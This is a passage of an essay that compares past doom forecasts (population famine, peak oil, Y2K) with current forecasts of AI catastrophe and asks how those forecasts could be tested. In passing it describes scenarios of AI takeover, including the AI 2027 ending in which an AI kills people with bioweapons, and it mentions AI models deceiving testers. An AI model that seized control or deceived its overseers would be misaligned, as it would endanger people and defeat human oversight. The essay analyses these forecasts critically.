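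Food per person is also an imperfect guide to famine. According to Our World in Data, food prices soared in Bangladesh in 1974 although food per person had not dropped significantly. Floods led traders and families to expect a shortage and hoard food, and the poorest could no longer afford to eat. In recent decades, wars and governments have caused most of the deadly famines. Ehrlich argued that overpopulation would lead to food shortages, and that shortages would lead to mass starvation. The shortages he predicted did not happen, and the link between food supply and starvation was less reliable than he assumed.

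### The bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity made resources more plentiful over time, challenged the pessimists to a bet. They could choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two physicists, John Holdren and John Harte, accepted and chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten.

On paper, the three bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later, the two sides would work out the inflation-adjusted cost of the same quantities. Simon would pay the difference if the total had risen above $1,000, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if the total had fallen.

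World population grew by more than 800 million during those ten years, but the real price of all five metals fell. The basket that had cost $1,000 now cost about $424, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was partly lucky, because metal prices were high in 1980 and the price of tin collapsed in 1985, when the international body supporting it ran out of money. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won more than half of them. The original bet covered only one decade of prices, which is a small sample for judging either side.

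The bet was a reasonable test of whether growing demand would soon make metals scarce, which Ehrlich also believed. It could not test his prediction that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people, because metal prices can fall during a decade of bad harvests and can rise when factories are busy, even if everyone is eating well.

### Why *The Limits to Growth* gave no date

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took more care than Ehrlich to connect the trends. Their computer model, World3, tracked population, food, industrial output, pollution and remaining non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. In the model, more industry means more food, but it also uses up resources and causes pollution, which reduces harvests and shortens lives.

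The team ran the model many times with different assumptions. In the "standard run", where people carry on as before, shrinking resources bring down industry and then population during the twenty-first century. With twice the resources, the collapse comes later and pollution causes it instead. If people limit births and industrial growth early enough, the model settles into a steady state.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented scenarios, each showing what would follow from one set of assumptions. The printed graphs labelled only the years 1900 and 2100. Its main conclusion was that, if nothing changed, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072.

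A table separate from the book's scenarios showed that gold would run out by 1981 and oil by 1992 if consumption kept growing and nobody found more reserves. The same table gave oil fifty years if the reserves were five times as large. Critics often mock the earlier dates as failed predictions, which is unfair, but the team's caution did make the scenarios hard to test. For the first several decades, a run that ends in collapse looks much like one that does not.

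### How Hubbert's curve works

Hubbert tried to do for oil what World3 did not attempt, and work out a year. His curve follows from a simple assumption about how an oil region develops. At first production feeds on itself: each successful well brings in money and shows geologists where to drill next. Later the large fields are all in use, and companies have to work harder for what remains. If Q is all the oil produced so far and U is all the oil that anyone will ever recover, this can be written as:

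output per year = k × Q × (1 − Q/U)

Here k is the rate at which production grows in the early years, when Q is tiny compared with U and the bracket is close to 1. As Q approaches U, the bracket shrinks towards zero and so does output. Solving the equation gives cumulative production at any time t, where tp is the year of the peak:

Q = U / (1 + exp(−k(t − tp)))

Yearly output is proportional to Q × (U − Q), the oil already produced times the oil still to come. These two quantities always add up to U, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Output therefore peaks at Q = U/2, when half the oil has been produced. The graph of yearly output is a symmetrical bell, as *Peak oil 20 years later* (2018) describes.

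Rearranging the equation for Q gives the time left:

years to the peak = (1/k) × ln(U/Q − 1)

Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that the world has produced 900 billion barrels (Q) and k is 0.05. If U is 2,000 billion, U/Q − 1 is 1.22 and its natural logarithm is 0.20. Dividing by k puts the peak about 4 years away. If U is 3,000 billion, the same steps put it about 17 years away. Peak oil theorists were so confident because an extra thousand billion barrels, more than the world had ever used, would delay the peak by only 13 years.

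The forecast is weakest in its estimate of U, the total amount of oil that can be recovered. While cumulative production, Q, is small, output grows at roughly the rate k whatever U is, so the curves for 2,000 and 3,000 billion barrels start out almost the same. The estimate matters most at this early stage, when a forecaster can't infer U from production figures and has to estimate it from geology.

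### Hubbert was right for 38 years

Hubbert presented his forecast in a paper titled *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* at a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio in March 1956. He drew the curves by hand and added the equation for them in later work. He used two estimates of U, the total amount of oil the United States would ever produce. An estimate of 150 billion barrels gave a peak in about 1965, and 200 billion gave a peak in about 1970. On the higher estimate, output would reach around 3 billion barrels a year before it declined, according to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*.

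American oil output peaked in 1970, as Hubbert had forecast, at about 3.5 billion barrels a year. It then fell for 38 years, and his followers came to regard him as a prophet. But production began to rise in 2009 and passed the old record in 2018. Deming concludes in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* that this rise effectively falsified the theory. He adds that the theory was flawed from the start, because Hubbert himself had conceded that production need not follow a single curve.

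If the forecast is drawn as a symmetrical curve with 200 billion barrels in total and a peak of 3 billion barrels a year in 1970, it gives US oil production of about 0.4 billion barrels for 2025. The United States actually produced nearly 5 billion barrels that year, or about 13.6 million barrels a day.

Hubbert had a partial defence. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* points out that he based the forecast on the technology and discovery rate of his day, so it can be read as conditional on circumstances that later changed. His followers remembered his one great success, but his other forecasts did worse, and shale was not the cause. In the same 1956 paper, he expected world output to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. The world produced roughly twice that in 2000, and output was still growing. Oil & Gas Journal's *Flaws seen in resource models behind crisis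 forecasts for oil supply, price* criticised his method in the late 1990s for consistently understating how much oil and gas there was.

### The world peak that moved

Campbell and Laherrère (1998), in *The End of Cheap Oil*, focused mostly on estimating how much oil could ever be recovered. They argued that official reserve figures were unreliable because several members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, had suddenly reported much larger reserves in the 1980s without finding much new oil. Countries with larger reserves could claim larger export quotas. They also counted each field's oil in the year the field was discovered, and by that measure discoveries had been falling since the 1960s.

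Campbell and Laherrère concluded that the world had used about 800 billion barrels of conventional oil and had about 1,000 billion left. With a growth rate (k) of 0.05, the logistic formula puts the peak four or five years away. They were more cautious and predicted a peak within ten years.

Other analysts had the same data and disagreed about the year. For the US Department of Energy, Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling (2005) collected a dozen forecasts in *Peaking of World Oil Production*. About half put the peak between 2006 and 2010. The earliest, 2006 to 2007, came from an Iranian oil executive. Laherrère now said 2010 to 2020, Shell said 2025 or later, and the energy economist Michael Lynch saw no peak coming. *Peaking Oil Production*, a shorter article by the same three in *Issues in Science and Technology*, said that even the optimistic forecasts put the peak less than twenty years away.

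Those twenty years have passed, and world oil supply rose from about 75 million barrels a day in 1998 to about 106 million in 2025. These International Energy Agency figures include biofuels and liquids from natural gas.

Campbell and Laherrère were arguably nearly right about what they literally forecast, which was the peak of conventional oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells. The International Energy Agency later placed the peak of conventional crude in about 2008. Most of the growth in oil supply since then came from American shale, Canadian oil sands and liquids from natural gas. The two men knew about unconventional oil. Their main mistake was thinking that companies would struggle to find the time and money to expand it quickly enough.

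Peak oil forecasters also expected prices to rise, and they did. A barrel of crude cost about $12 at the end of 1998, reached $147 in July 2008 and averaged around $100 from 2011 to 2014. People drove less and airlines suffered. The popular peak oil movement had expected industrial society to break down when oil became scarce and expensive, but it did not come close to doing so.

### Y2K had a certain date and unknown damage

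The calendar determined when the Y2K bug would occur, though a few programs that processed future dates failed early. On 28 December 1999, thousands of card machines in British shops began rejecting payments because they checked dates four working days ahead.

To forecast the damage, an analyst needed to know how many systems used dates, how many of those handled the year 2000 wrongly, how many their owners would leave unrepaired, and what else would stop when each one failed. None of this information was available. Companies had often lost the source code of programs they still ran. Factories and power stations contained huge numbers of embedded chips, and most owners could not say which ones tracked the date. Firms reported on their own progress and had good reasons to sound reassuring.

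Small differences in these unknowns led to very different forecasts. Take a company that depends on 1,000 programs, each with a probability p of failing badly. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^1000

If p is 1 in 1,000, the probability is 63 percent. If p is 1 in 10,000, it is about 10 percent. Nobody in 1998 could have told which case was true, but across a handful of such companies, a manager would face near-certain trouble in the first case and have a fair chance of no trouble in the second.

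Y2K failures were also unlikely to be independent, because organisations relied on one another's computers. A small fault that engineers could fix on a normal day might last for weeks if everyone needed them at once. This was the strongest technical argument for alarm, but it was almost impossible to check because no one could test all the world's computers together.

The Y2K forecasts agreed on the date but not on how serious the problem would be. Gartner, a technology research firm, estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent. Gary North expected governments to fall. Peter de Jager, who had done much to raise the alarm, announced in early 1999 that programmers had made enough progress to avoid the worst.

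Electricity, telephones and banks worked on 1 January 2000, and no Y2K recession followed. People still dispute how far repairs explain this. The failures were scattered and mostly minor. Radiation monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant, without endangering anyone. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its computer recorded a film as a hundred years overdue. A faulty Y2K repair caused the most serious known military failure. The ground system that processed images from American spy satellites stopped working for several hours, then ran at reduced capacity for days.

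The worst human harm from Y2K came from a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, that kept running but miscalculated pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. That risk depends heavily on the mother's age, which the program got wrong after the new year. Staff noticed only in May, by which time more than 150 women had received incorrect results. Some of the women who had been told they were at low risk went on to have babies with the condition. Programmers had warned about silent errors like this one, but the harm was limited to dozens of families and the error did not spread to other systems.

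### What the forecasters left out

Ehrlich's doubling times and Hubbert's equation leave out prices. When something becomes scarce, its price usually rises, and people then use less of it, look harder for more or switch to something else. For oil, this means that U, the amount worth recovering, changes with price and technology. Shale rock in Texas and North Dakota held very little recoverable oil at $12 a barrel, but a great deal at $100, once companies had learned to drill sideways through the rock and crack it with high-pressure water. In the earlier example, raising U from 2,000 to 4,000 billion barrels moves the peak from 4 years away to 25.

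Substitution affected the metals too, as telephone companies replaced copper cable with glass fibre and drinks makers replaced tinned steel with aluminium. Economists similarly complained that users could assume better technology in World3, but the model had no prices to encourage anyone to invent it.

Ehrlich and von Foerster also assumed that the birth rate would stay roughly the same. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have a little over two. Meanwhile, farmers roughly tripled their grain harvest per hectare, largely with new seeds, fertiliser and irrigation.

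The forecasters understandably left such things out, since nobody can put an invention into an equation before it exists. But leaving an invention out amounts to assuming that it will never come. Their opponents faced the same difficulty. Simon was confident because resources had long been getting cheaper, so he too was extending a trend. In 1980 he could not have said which new methods would appear or guaranteed that they would arrive in time. High prices give people a reason to look for a substitute, but they don't ensure that one exists.

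For Y2K, the missing element was repair, and everyone knew how to do it, so de Jager could change his forecast as the work progressed. Fatalists such as North overlooked that managers would repair the most important systems first, and they underestimated how easily people cope with small failures. On 31 December 2000, a day that programmers had apparently forgotten to check, some of Norway's newest trains would not start. Engineers got them running by setting their clocks back a month.

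## How are forecasts of AI catastrophe built, and what would show them wrong?

Ehrlich put a disaster and a decade into the same prediction, so anyone could check it once the decade was over. People who warn about AI often make only part of such a prediction. Some forecast when AI will reach a certain capability, such as doing AI research without human help. Others estimate how likely a catastrophe is. A few combine the two in a dated warning. The parts are related as follows:

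chance of catastrophe by a date = chance that dangerous AI arrives in time × chance that it then causes a catastrophe by that date

Two people can arrive at the same overall risk of an AI catastrophe for different reasons. One may be 90 percent sure that dangerous AI will arrive by 2036, but give it only a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then. Another may give it a 12 percent chance of arriving by 2036, but a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does. Both put the overall risk at about 11 percent. If such AI arrived in 2030 and did no great harm by 2036, the first person would be unsurprised and the second would have been badly wrong.

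Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, as Lichtenberg reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). He gave the figure in September 2026 in support of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's estimate includes a guess about timing, since AI that arrived in 2040 could not kill anyone by 2036. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without a date, according to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

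In November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a much nearer date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his view that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that such warnings can refer to different events. AI systems might visibly take charge, or they might pass a "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome, while daily life continues as before. People could easily check a prediction of a visible takeover, but they might argue for years about whether the point of no return had passed.

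### How *AI 2027* got its dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known recent forecast of when AI will reach a capability, as a story. They described the next few years in as much detail as they could, with "predictive accuracy" as their goal. They drew on existing trends, war games, expert comments and Kokotajlo's experience as an OpenAI employee. Starting with the period up to mid-2025, they wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process.

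In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent. In the worse of the two endings, an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in its way.

Eli Lifland, another member of the team, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the main tradeoff is that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people something specific to examine. A story with ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, has only an 11 percent chance of being entirely right. It therefore makes more sense to score the parts of *AI 2027* separately than to ask whether the whole story will come true.

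The year in the title has caused much confusion. When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought the chance of arrival reached 50 percent. By publication his median had moved to 2028, though the team still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The most likely year and the median can differ considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to 2027, 17 percent to 2028, 14 percent to 2029, and spreads the remaining 49 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027 and the median is 2029, but the forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it won't happen in 2027.

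When Kokotajlo's median later moved to 2030, newspapers reported that he had delayed the possible destruction of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected that journalists had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. The group admitted that it had not displayed the old medians very prominently. It had also put a single year in the scenario's title, so it was reasonable for readers to remember that year.

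Pinker, a psychologist who criticizes the AI warnings, makes a related mistake. He notes that Alexander has given no date for extinction, then remarks that 2027 is only about six weeks away. But 2027 was the year the team thought AI was most likely to reach human level. Even in the scenario's worse ending, people survive until 2030.

### From a growth rate to a date

The group has since published models that anyone can rerun with different numbers. The simplest, which AI Futures Project described in August 2026, predicts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate:

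months left = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. Doubling the target to 40 adds only about five months. Peak oil theorists drew confidence from a similar feature of Hubbert's curve, in which an extra trillion barrels barely delayed the peak.

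The forecast depends much more on the growth rate. If the doubling time is ten months, the date moves to early 2030, and if growth stalls, the predicted event may never happen. Von Foerster's doomsday formula failed because population growth slowed. AI progress could slow too, for example because of a shortage of useful training data, and Lifland pushes his forecast later to allow for this. It could also speed up because AI helps build its successors, an effect with no counterpart in population growth or oil production.

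Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, gave nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because he says he "just made guesses about the parameters" for each method, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted what they already believed.

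### Dates that moved in both directions

The group has published a history of its members' forecasts, which few forecasters do. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the year AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
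| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

In April 2026 both men moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to AI improving at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo had also thought that an AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could replace human programmers. He cut this to one year because a new model had impressed him, a judgment that may be sound but that nobody else can check.

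Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was also taken by surprise. Early in 2026 he set out to explain why people had started to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than before. He recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) that everything changed just as he was finishing the research.

The largest revision came in November. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speedup so soon at less than 4 percent. They now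 all think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

They deserve credit for announcing that their model had failed. But they changed their minds mostly because of one report, and METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Mowshowitz thinks they may have overreacted and puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

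Ehrlich and the peak oil theorists mostly moved their dates later as the old ones approached. The AI dates have moved both ways, as they would if the forecasters were responding to evidence rather than protecting a belief. But the swings are large, and two colleagues who share the same data remained years apart, so their evidence can apparently support a wide range of dates. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out in August that the two men's forecasts had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median was by then less than two and a half years away. One of the forecasters replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst".

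### "They were 90 percent right"

A capability forecast can be checked once its date passes. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) objects in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* that forecasters who give only a probability of catastrophe always have an excuse. He recalls that the international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Morgenthau's certainty hurt his credibility as the years went by. Mueller considers people who give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade "more cagey", because they can say they were 90 percent right if humanity survives.

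The Brier score, the usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a decade passes without a catastrophe, a forecast of 10 percent for that decade scores 0.01, a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.81, and a forecast of no risk scores a perfect 0. The sceptic who saw no risk would therefore do best, but only slightly better than someone who forecast 10 percent.

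Bayes' rule shows how much a reader's opinion should change. Take a reader who thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 10 percent per decade and that there is no risk at all. A quiet decade had a 90 percent chance of happening if the risk was real, and was certain if it was not. The reader's new belief in the risk is therefore:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47 percent

If the rival theory had given catastrophe a 90 percent chance, the same quiet decade would have reduced belief in that theory from 50 percent to 9 percent. Morgenthau claimed that nothing could prevent the war. If he had set a deadline and it had passed without war, belief in his claim would have fallen to zero.

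Mueller is right that the more cautious forecast is much harder to discredit. It would take 22 quiet decades to reduce belief in the 10 percent theory as far as one quiet decade reduces belief in the 90 percent theory. But this follows from the size of the number, and would be just as true if an honest engineer gave a dam a 10 percent chance of bursting. The engineer could cite other dams as evidence, but Hubinger has no other extinctions to cite, so his figure carries little weight without the argument behind it. He also said "more than 10 percent", so nobody can tell whether to test a forecast of 11 percent or one of 50 percent.

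### The doctor and the drug

People who have warned about AI for years are also accused of raising too many false alarms. Alexander answers this complaint with a story in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and then at 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

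Alexander writes that critics of a California AI safety bill reasoned much as the patient did. They objected that safety advocates had worried about models a hundred times smaller, and then ten times smaller, and that both had proved harmless. He replies that AI will surely be able to do something dangerous eventually, such as break into important computer systems, but nobody knows how large a model that would take. A sensible person therefore checks each larger model and expects the first several checks to find nothing.

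A simple calculation, not Alexander's, shows how the patient and the doctor can both have a point. Suppose the smallest lethal dose is equally likely to fall in any of five ranges: up to 100 mg, 100 to 250, 250 to 500, 500 to 1,000, or above 1,000. At the start, 1,000 mg has an 80 percent chance of killing the patient. After the patient survives 500 mg, only the last two ranges remain, and the chance falls to 50 percent. The patient then has reason to worry less about the drug in general, but more about the next dose, 1,000 mg, than about the first, which carried a risk of 20 percent.

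How much a quiet decade should count against a warning depends on when the danger is supposed to begin. The calculation about Mueller's objection assumed a constant risk of 10 percent per decade, or about 1 percent per year. On that assumption, each quiet year counts a little against the warning. But most people in the AI safety movement fear systems that do not exist yet. Suppose their theory is that there is no danger until AI can run AI research unaided, and then a 30 percent chance of catastrophe in the next ten years. A decade in which no such AI appears is equally likely whether the theory is true or false, so a reader who gave the theory a 50 percent chance of being true would still give it 50 percent. Ten quiet years after such AI appears would lower that to 41 percent.

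The absence of a disaster before about 2020 is therefore almost no evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Years without a disaster will be much stronger evidence once AI systems begin to do most AI research. If Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027, that evidence could start to accumulate soon.

Alexander also gives a hypothetical case that his argument does not cover, in which a woman warns before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. She cannot use the doctor's excuse, because nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election. The more confident she was, the more faith her listeners should lose in her. If she said 90 percent per term, and they found that as credible as their own estimate of nearly zero, they would start with a combined estimate of about 45 percent. After three terms in which democracy survived, their estimate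 for the next one would fall to 0.09 percent. If she had said 2 percent, they should hardly change their minds.

AI is more like the drug than the election in that its capabilities keep rising. Every drug is lethal at some dose, and AI will probably be dangerous to someone at some level of capability, but it doesn't follow from Alexander's premise that there is a level at which AI would kill everyone. Methods of control may also improve along with the models, much as a patient can develop a tolerance to a drug.

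Alexander's argument would also have protected the earlier movements from being proved wrong. Some number of people is too many for the Earth to feed, and oil production must fall eventually. After every good harvest, Ehrlich could have said that the population was not yet large enough to cause famine. Critics could prove him wrong only because he had predicted famines in a particular decade, and the world's food supply grew faster than its population in that decade. Alexander's argument is a good reason to keep checking, but it doesn't support any particular date or probability. People who use it should say in advance what level of AI capability, if reached without catastrophe, they would accept as disproving their fears.

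### A warning with no year in it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent machine with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They name no year because they regard the outcome as much easier to predict than the timing. A chess novice playing a grandmaster can similarly be confident of losing without knowing on which move.

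Until someone builds such a machine, years without a catastrophe are not evidence against a claim of this form, and a successful ban would leave it untested for ever. Undated warnings also have a long history. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that most people who feared for civilisation between the world wars named no particular weapon, and that many began only after 1945 to expect a specific technology to destroy it within their own lifetimes.

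Yet the book's claim would be very easy to refute once someone built superintelligence. If a reader thinks it equally likely that superintelligence is harmless and that it has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, and people survive after it is built, the reader's belief in the second view drops to about 5 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares have therefore taken a bigger risk of being proved wrong than Hubinger has. But if they were right, nobody would be left to concede the argument, and people may disagree over whether a machine is superintelligent. AI already exceeds nearly all people at some kinds of mathematics, and nobody thinks this makes it superintelligent. The claim becomes impossible to refute if supporters decide what counts as superintelligence only after each new system has turned out to be safe.

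### How AI forecasts have scored

Forecasters can be scored much sooner on smaller predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. They found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, so a year of events in the scenario took about eighteen months. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent as more data came in.

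The scenario's predictions had mixed results. It predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most. By August 2026 there was no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects into one, which the scenario had predicted would happen by the middle of the year.

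The forecasters graded themselves, and the grades leave room for judgement. Because a graph AI Futures Project had published contained an error, its original forecast could be read in more than one way. It calculated that the length of programming tasks AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace on one reading and 0.66 times on another. Its least accurate prediction was about how much the public would care about AI. Replying in the comments on the August update, the team suggested that perhaps it should have left this prediction out of the tracking, since public interest does not make AI more capable. That is reasonable, but leaving it out would also have made the scenario look more accurate.

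Other forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI, a research group, examined a public survey in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81 percent. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half as much as those companies did.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has the longest record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, the editors graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is far better than Ehrlich did on famine, but a success rate of about half is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since someone who makes only safe predictions can be right every time.

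Bolder claims take longer to settle. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that forecast AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks as wrong his expectation that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. It leaves open the 2027 forecast and his forecast that the US government would start a formal project to build such AI by 2027 or 2028. His forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" between 2027 and 2029 and superintelligence in the 2030s are also still pending. So most people have so far graded the claims that matter least to the argument about catastrophe.

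Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, so its forecast can be tested very soon. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to define the prediction precisely enough for someone to prove it false, and gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true by that definition. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but suggested that the company should also have said what to expect along the way.

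### Almost nobody has scored the link to harm

Nearly all of these graded forecasts are about AI capability. Ehrlich also forecast population growth well, but he was wrong that it would lead to mass famine. Even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue would therefore not show whether more capable AI will cause a catastrophe.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. They collected 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause what, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of AI is impossible, described the current technology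 in much the same way but differed over how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

Both sides could turn some of this into predictions with dates. LeCun argues that people's own AI assistants will block other AI systems' attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He could forecast what share of such attempts an assistant will stop in a standard test two years from now. A pessimist could forecast that more capable models will deceive their testers more often, or that companies will increasingly discover serious faults only after release. None of these results would prove or rule out a catastrophe, but each would be more likely on one view than on the other, so by Bayes' rule it would count as evidence for that view.

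*AI 2027* contains a few predictions of this sort. It predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast, listed this as a possible miss. They were unsure because the prediction excluded behaviour that users provoked, and users had partly provoked Grok's.

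### More honest than Ehrlich, and harder to refute

On capability, the best AI forecasters are more honest than Ehrlich and about as easy to refute. They publish probabilities and old forecasts, and admit it when a model fails. Ehrlich wrote as though he were certain, and later admitted only that his dates were wrong. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been harder to test since August 2026, when it began forecasting only what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically possible. Its members also want companies and governments to slow down, and if they do, nobody will be able to show that the dates were wrong. The project could limit this problem by stating beforehand how long a pause would have to last to void the forecast.

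Forecasts of AI catastrophe are more honest than Ehrlich's forecasts but much harder to refute. A person who believes that the risk is 10 percent should say so, even though a forecast of 90 percent would be easier to test. Because Ehrlich was so overconfident, farmers could prove him wrong within about fifteen years. A decade without catastrophe would barely count against Hubinger's estimate, whether or not the estimate was sound. He and others who give such figures could say now which test results would lead them to halve or double their estimates, so that critics would have something to check well before 2036.

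## Which insiders gave the warnings, and what did they stand to gain?

Outsiders cannot yet check most estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI, so many people judge the estimates by who makes them. In the earlier cases, neither a forecaster's expertise nor their financial interests were an especially good guide to accuracy, though both are sensible to consider.

### The butterfly expert and the wheat breeder

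Ehrlich studied butterflies, and he knew a lot about how animal populations grow and crash but little about how farmers raise their harvests. Unlike butterflies, people can breed better crops when they need more food. In 1968 he wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971. Indian farmers were already sowing new high-yielding wheats, and the country's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

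Norman Borlaug, the American plant breeder who developed those wheats in Mexico, shared Ehrlich's fear of population growth, but he expected the danger a generation later because he knew what the new wheats could do. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture in December 1970, he called the new farming methods "a temporary success" and said that "the frightening power of human reproduction must also be curbed". He thought the methods could feed people for another three decades if farmers fully adopted them.

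Training in agriculture did not guarantee a better forecast. William Paddock, an agronomist who had worked in Central America, wrote *Famine 1975!* with his brother and was as wrong as Ehrlich. He had seen foreign aid projects disappoint and doubted that any new farming method could arrive in time.

Money explains little about these warnings. Ehrlich already had a secure post at Stanford and had little reason to expect a hurried paperback to sell two million copies. Borlaug had something to gain from alarm, since fear of famine brought in money for crop research. But telling his audience in Oslo that his wheat had solved the problem would have done more for his reputation.

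### Retired geologists and serving companies

Hubbert still worked for Shell in 1956, when he forecast that American oil production would peak. By his own account, someone from the head office called shortly before his speech to ask him to tone it down, and he refused.

Most of the later leaders had left the industry. Campbell had worked for Texaco, BP, Amoco and Fina, and Laherrère had spent 37 years at Total. Kenneth Deffeyes, who had known Hubbert at Shell, was a professor at Princeton when he published *Hubbert's Peak* in 2001. These men knew how oilfields behave, and no employer could silence them. They had books and advice to sell, but had far less money at stake than the oil companies did.

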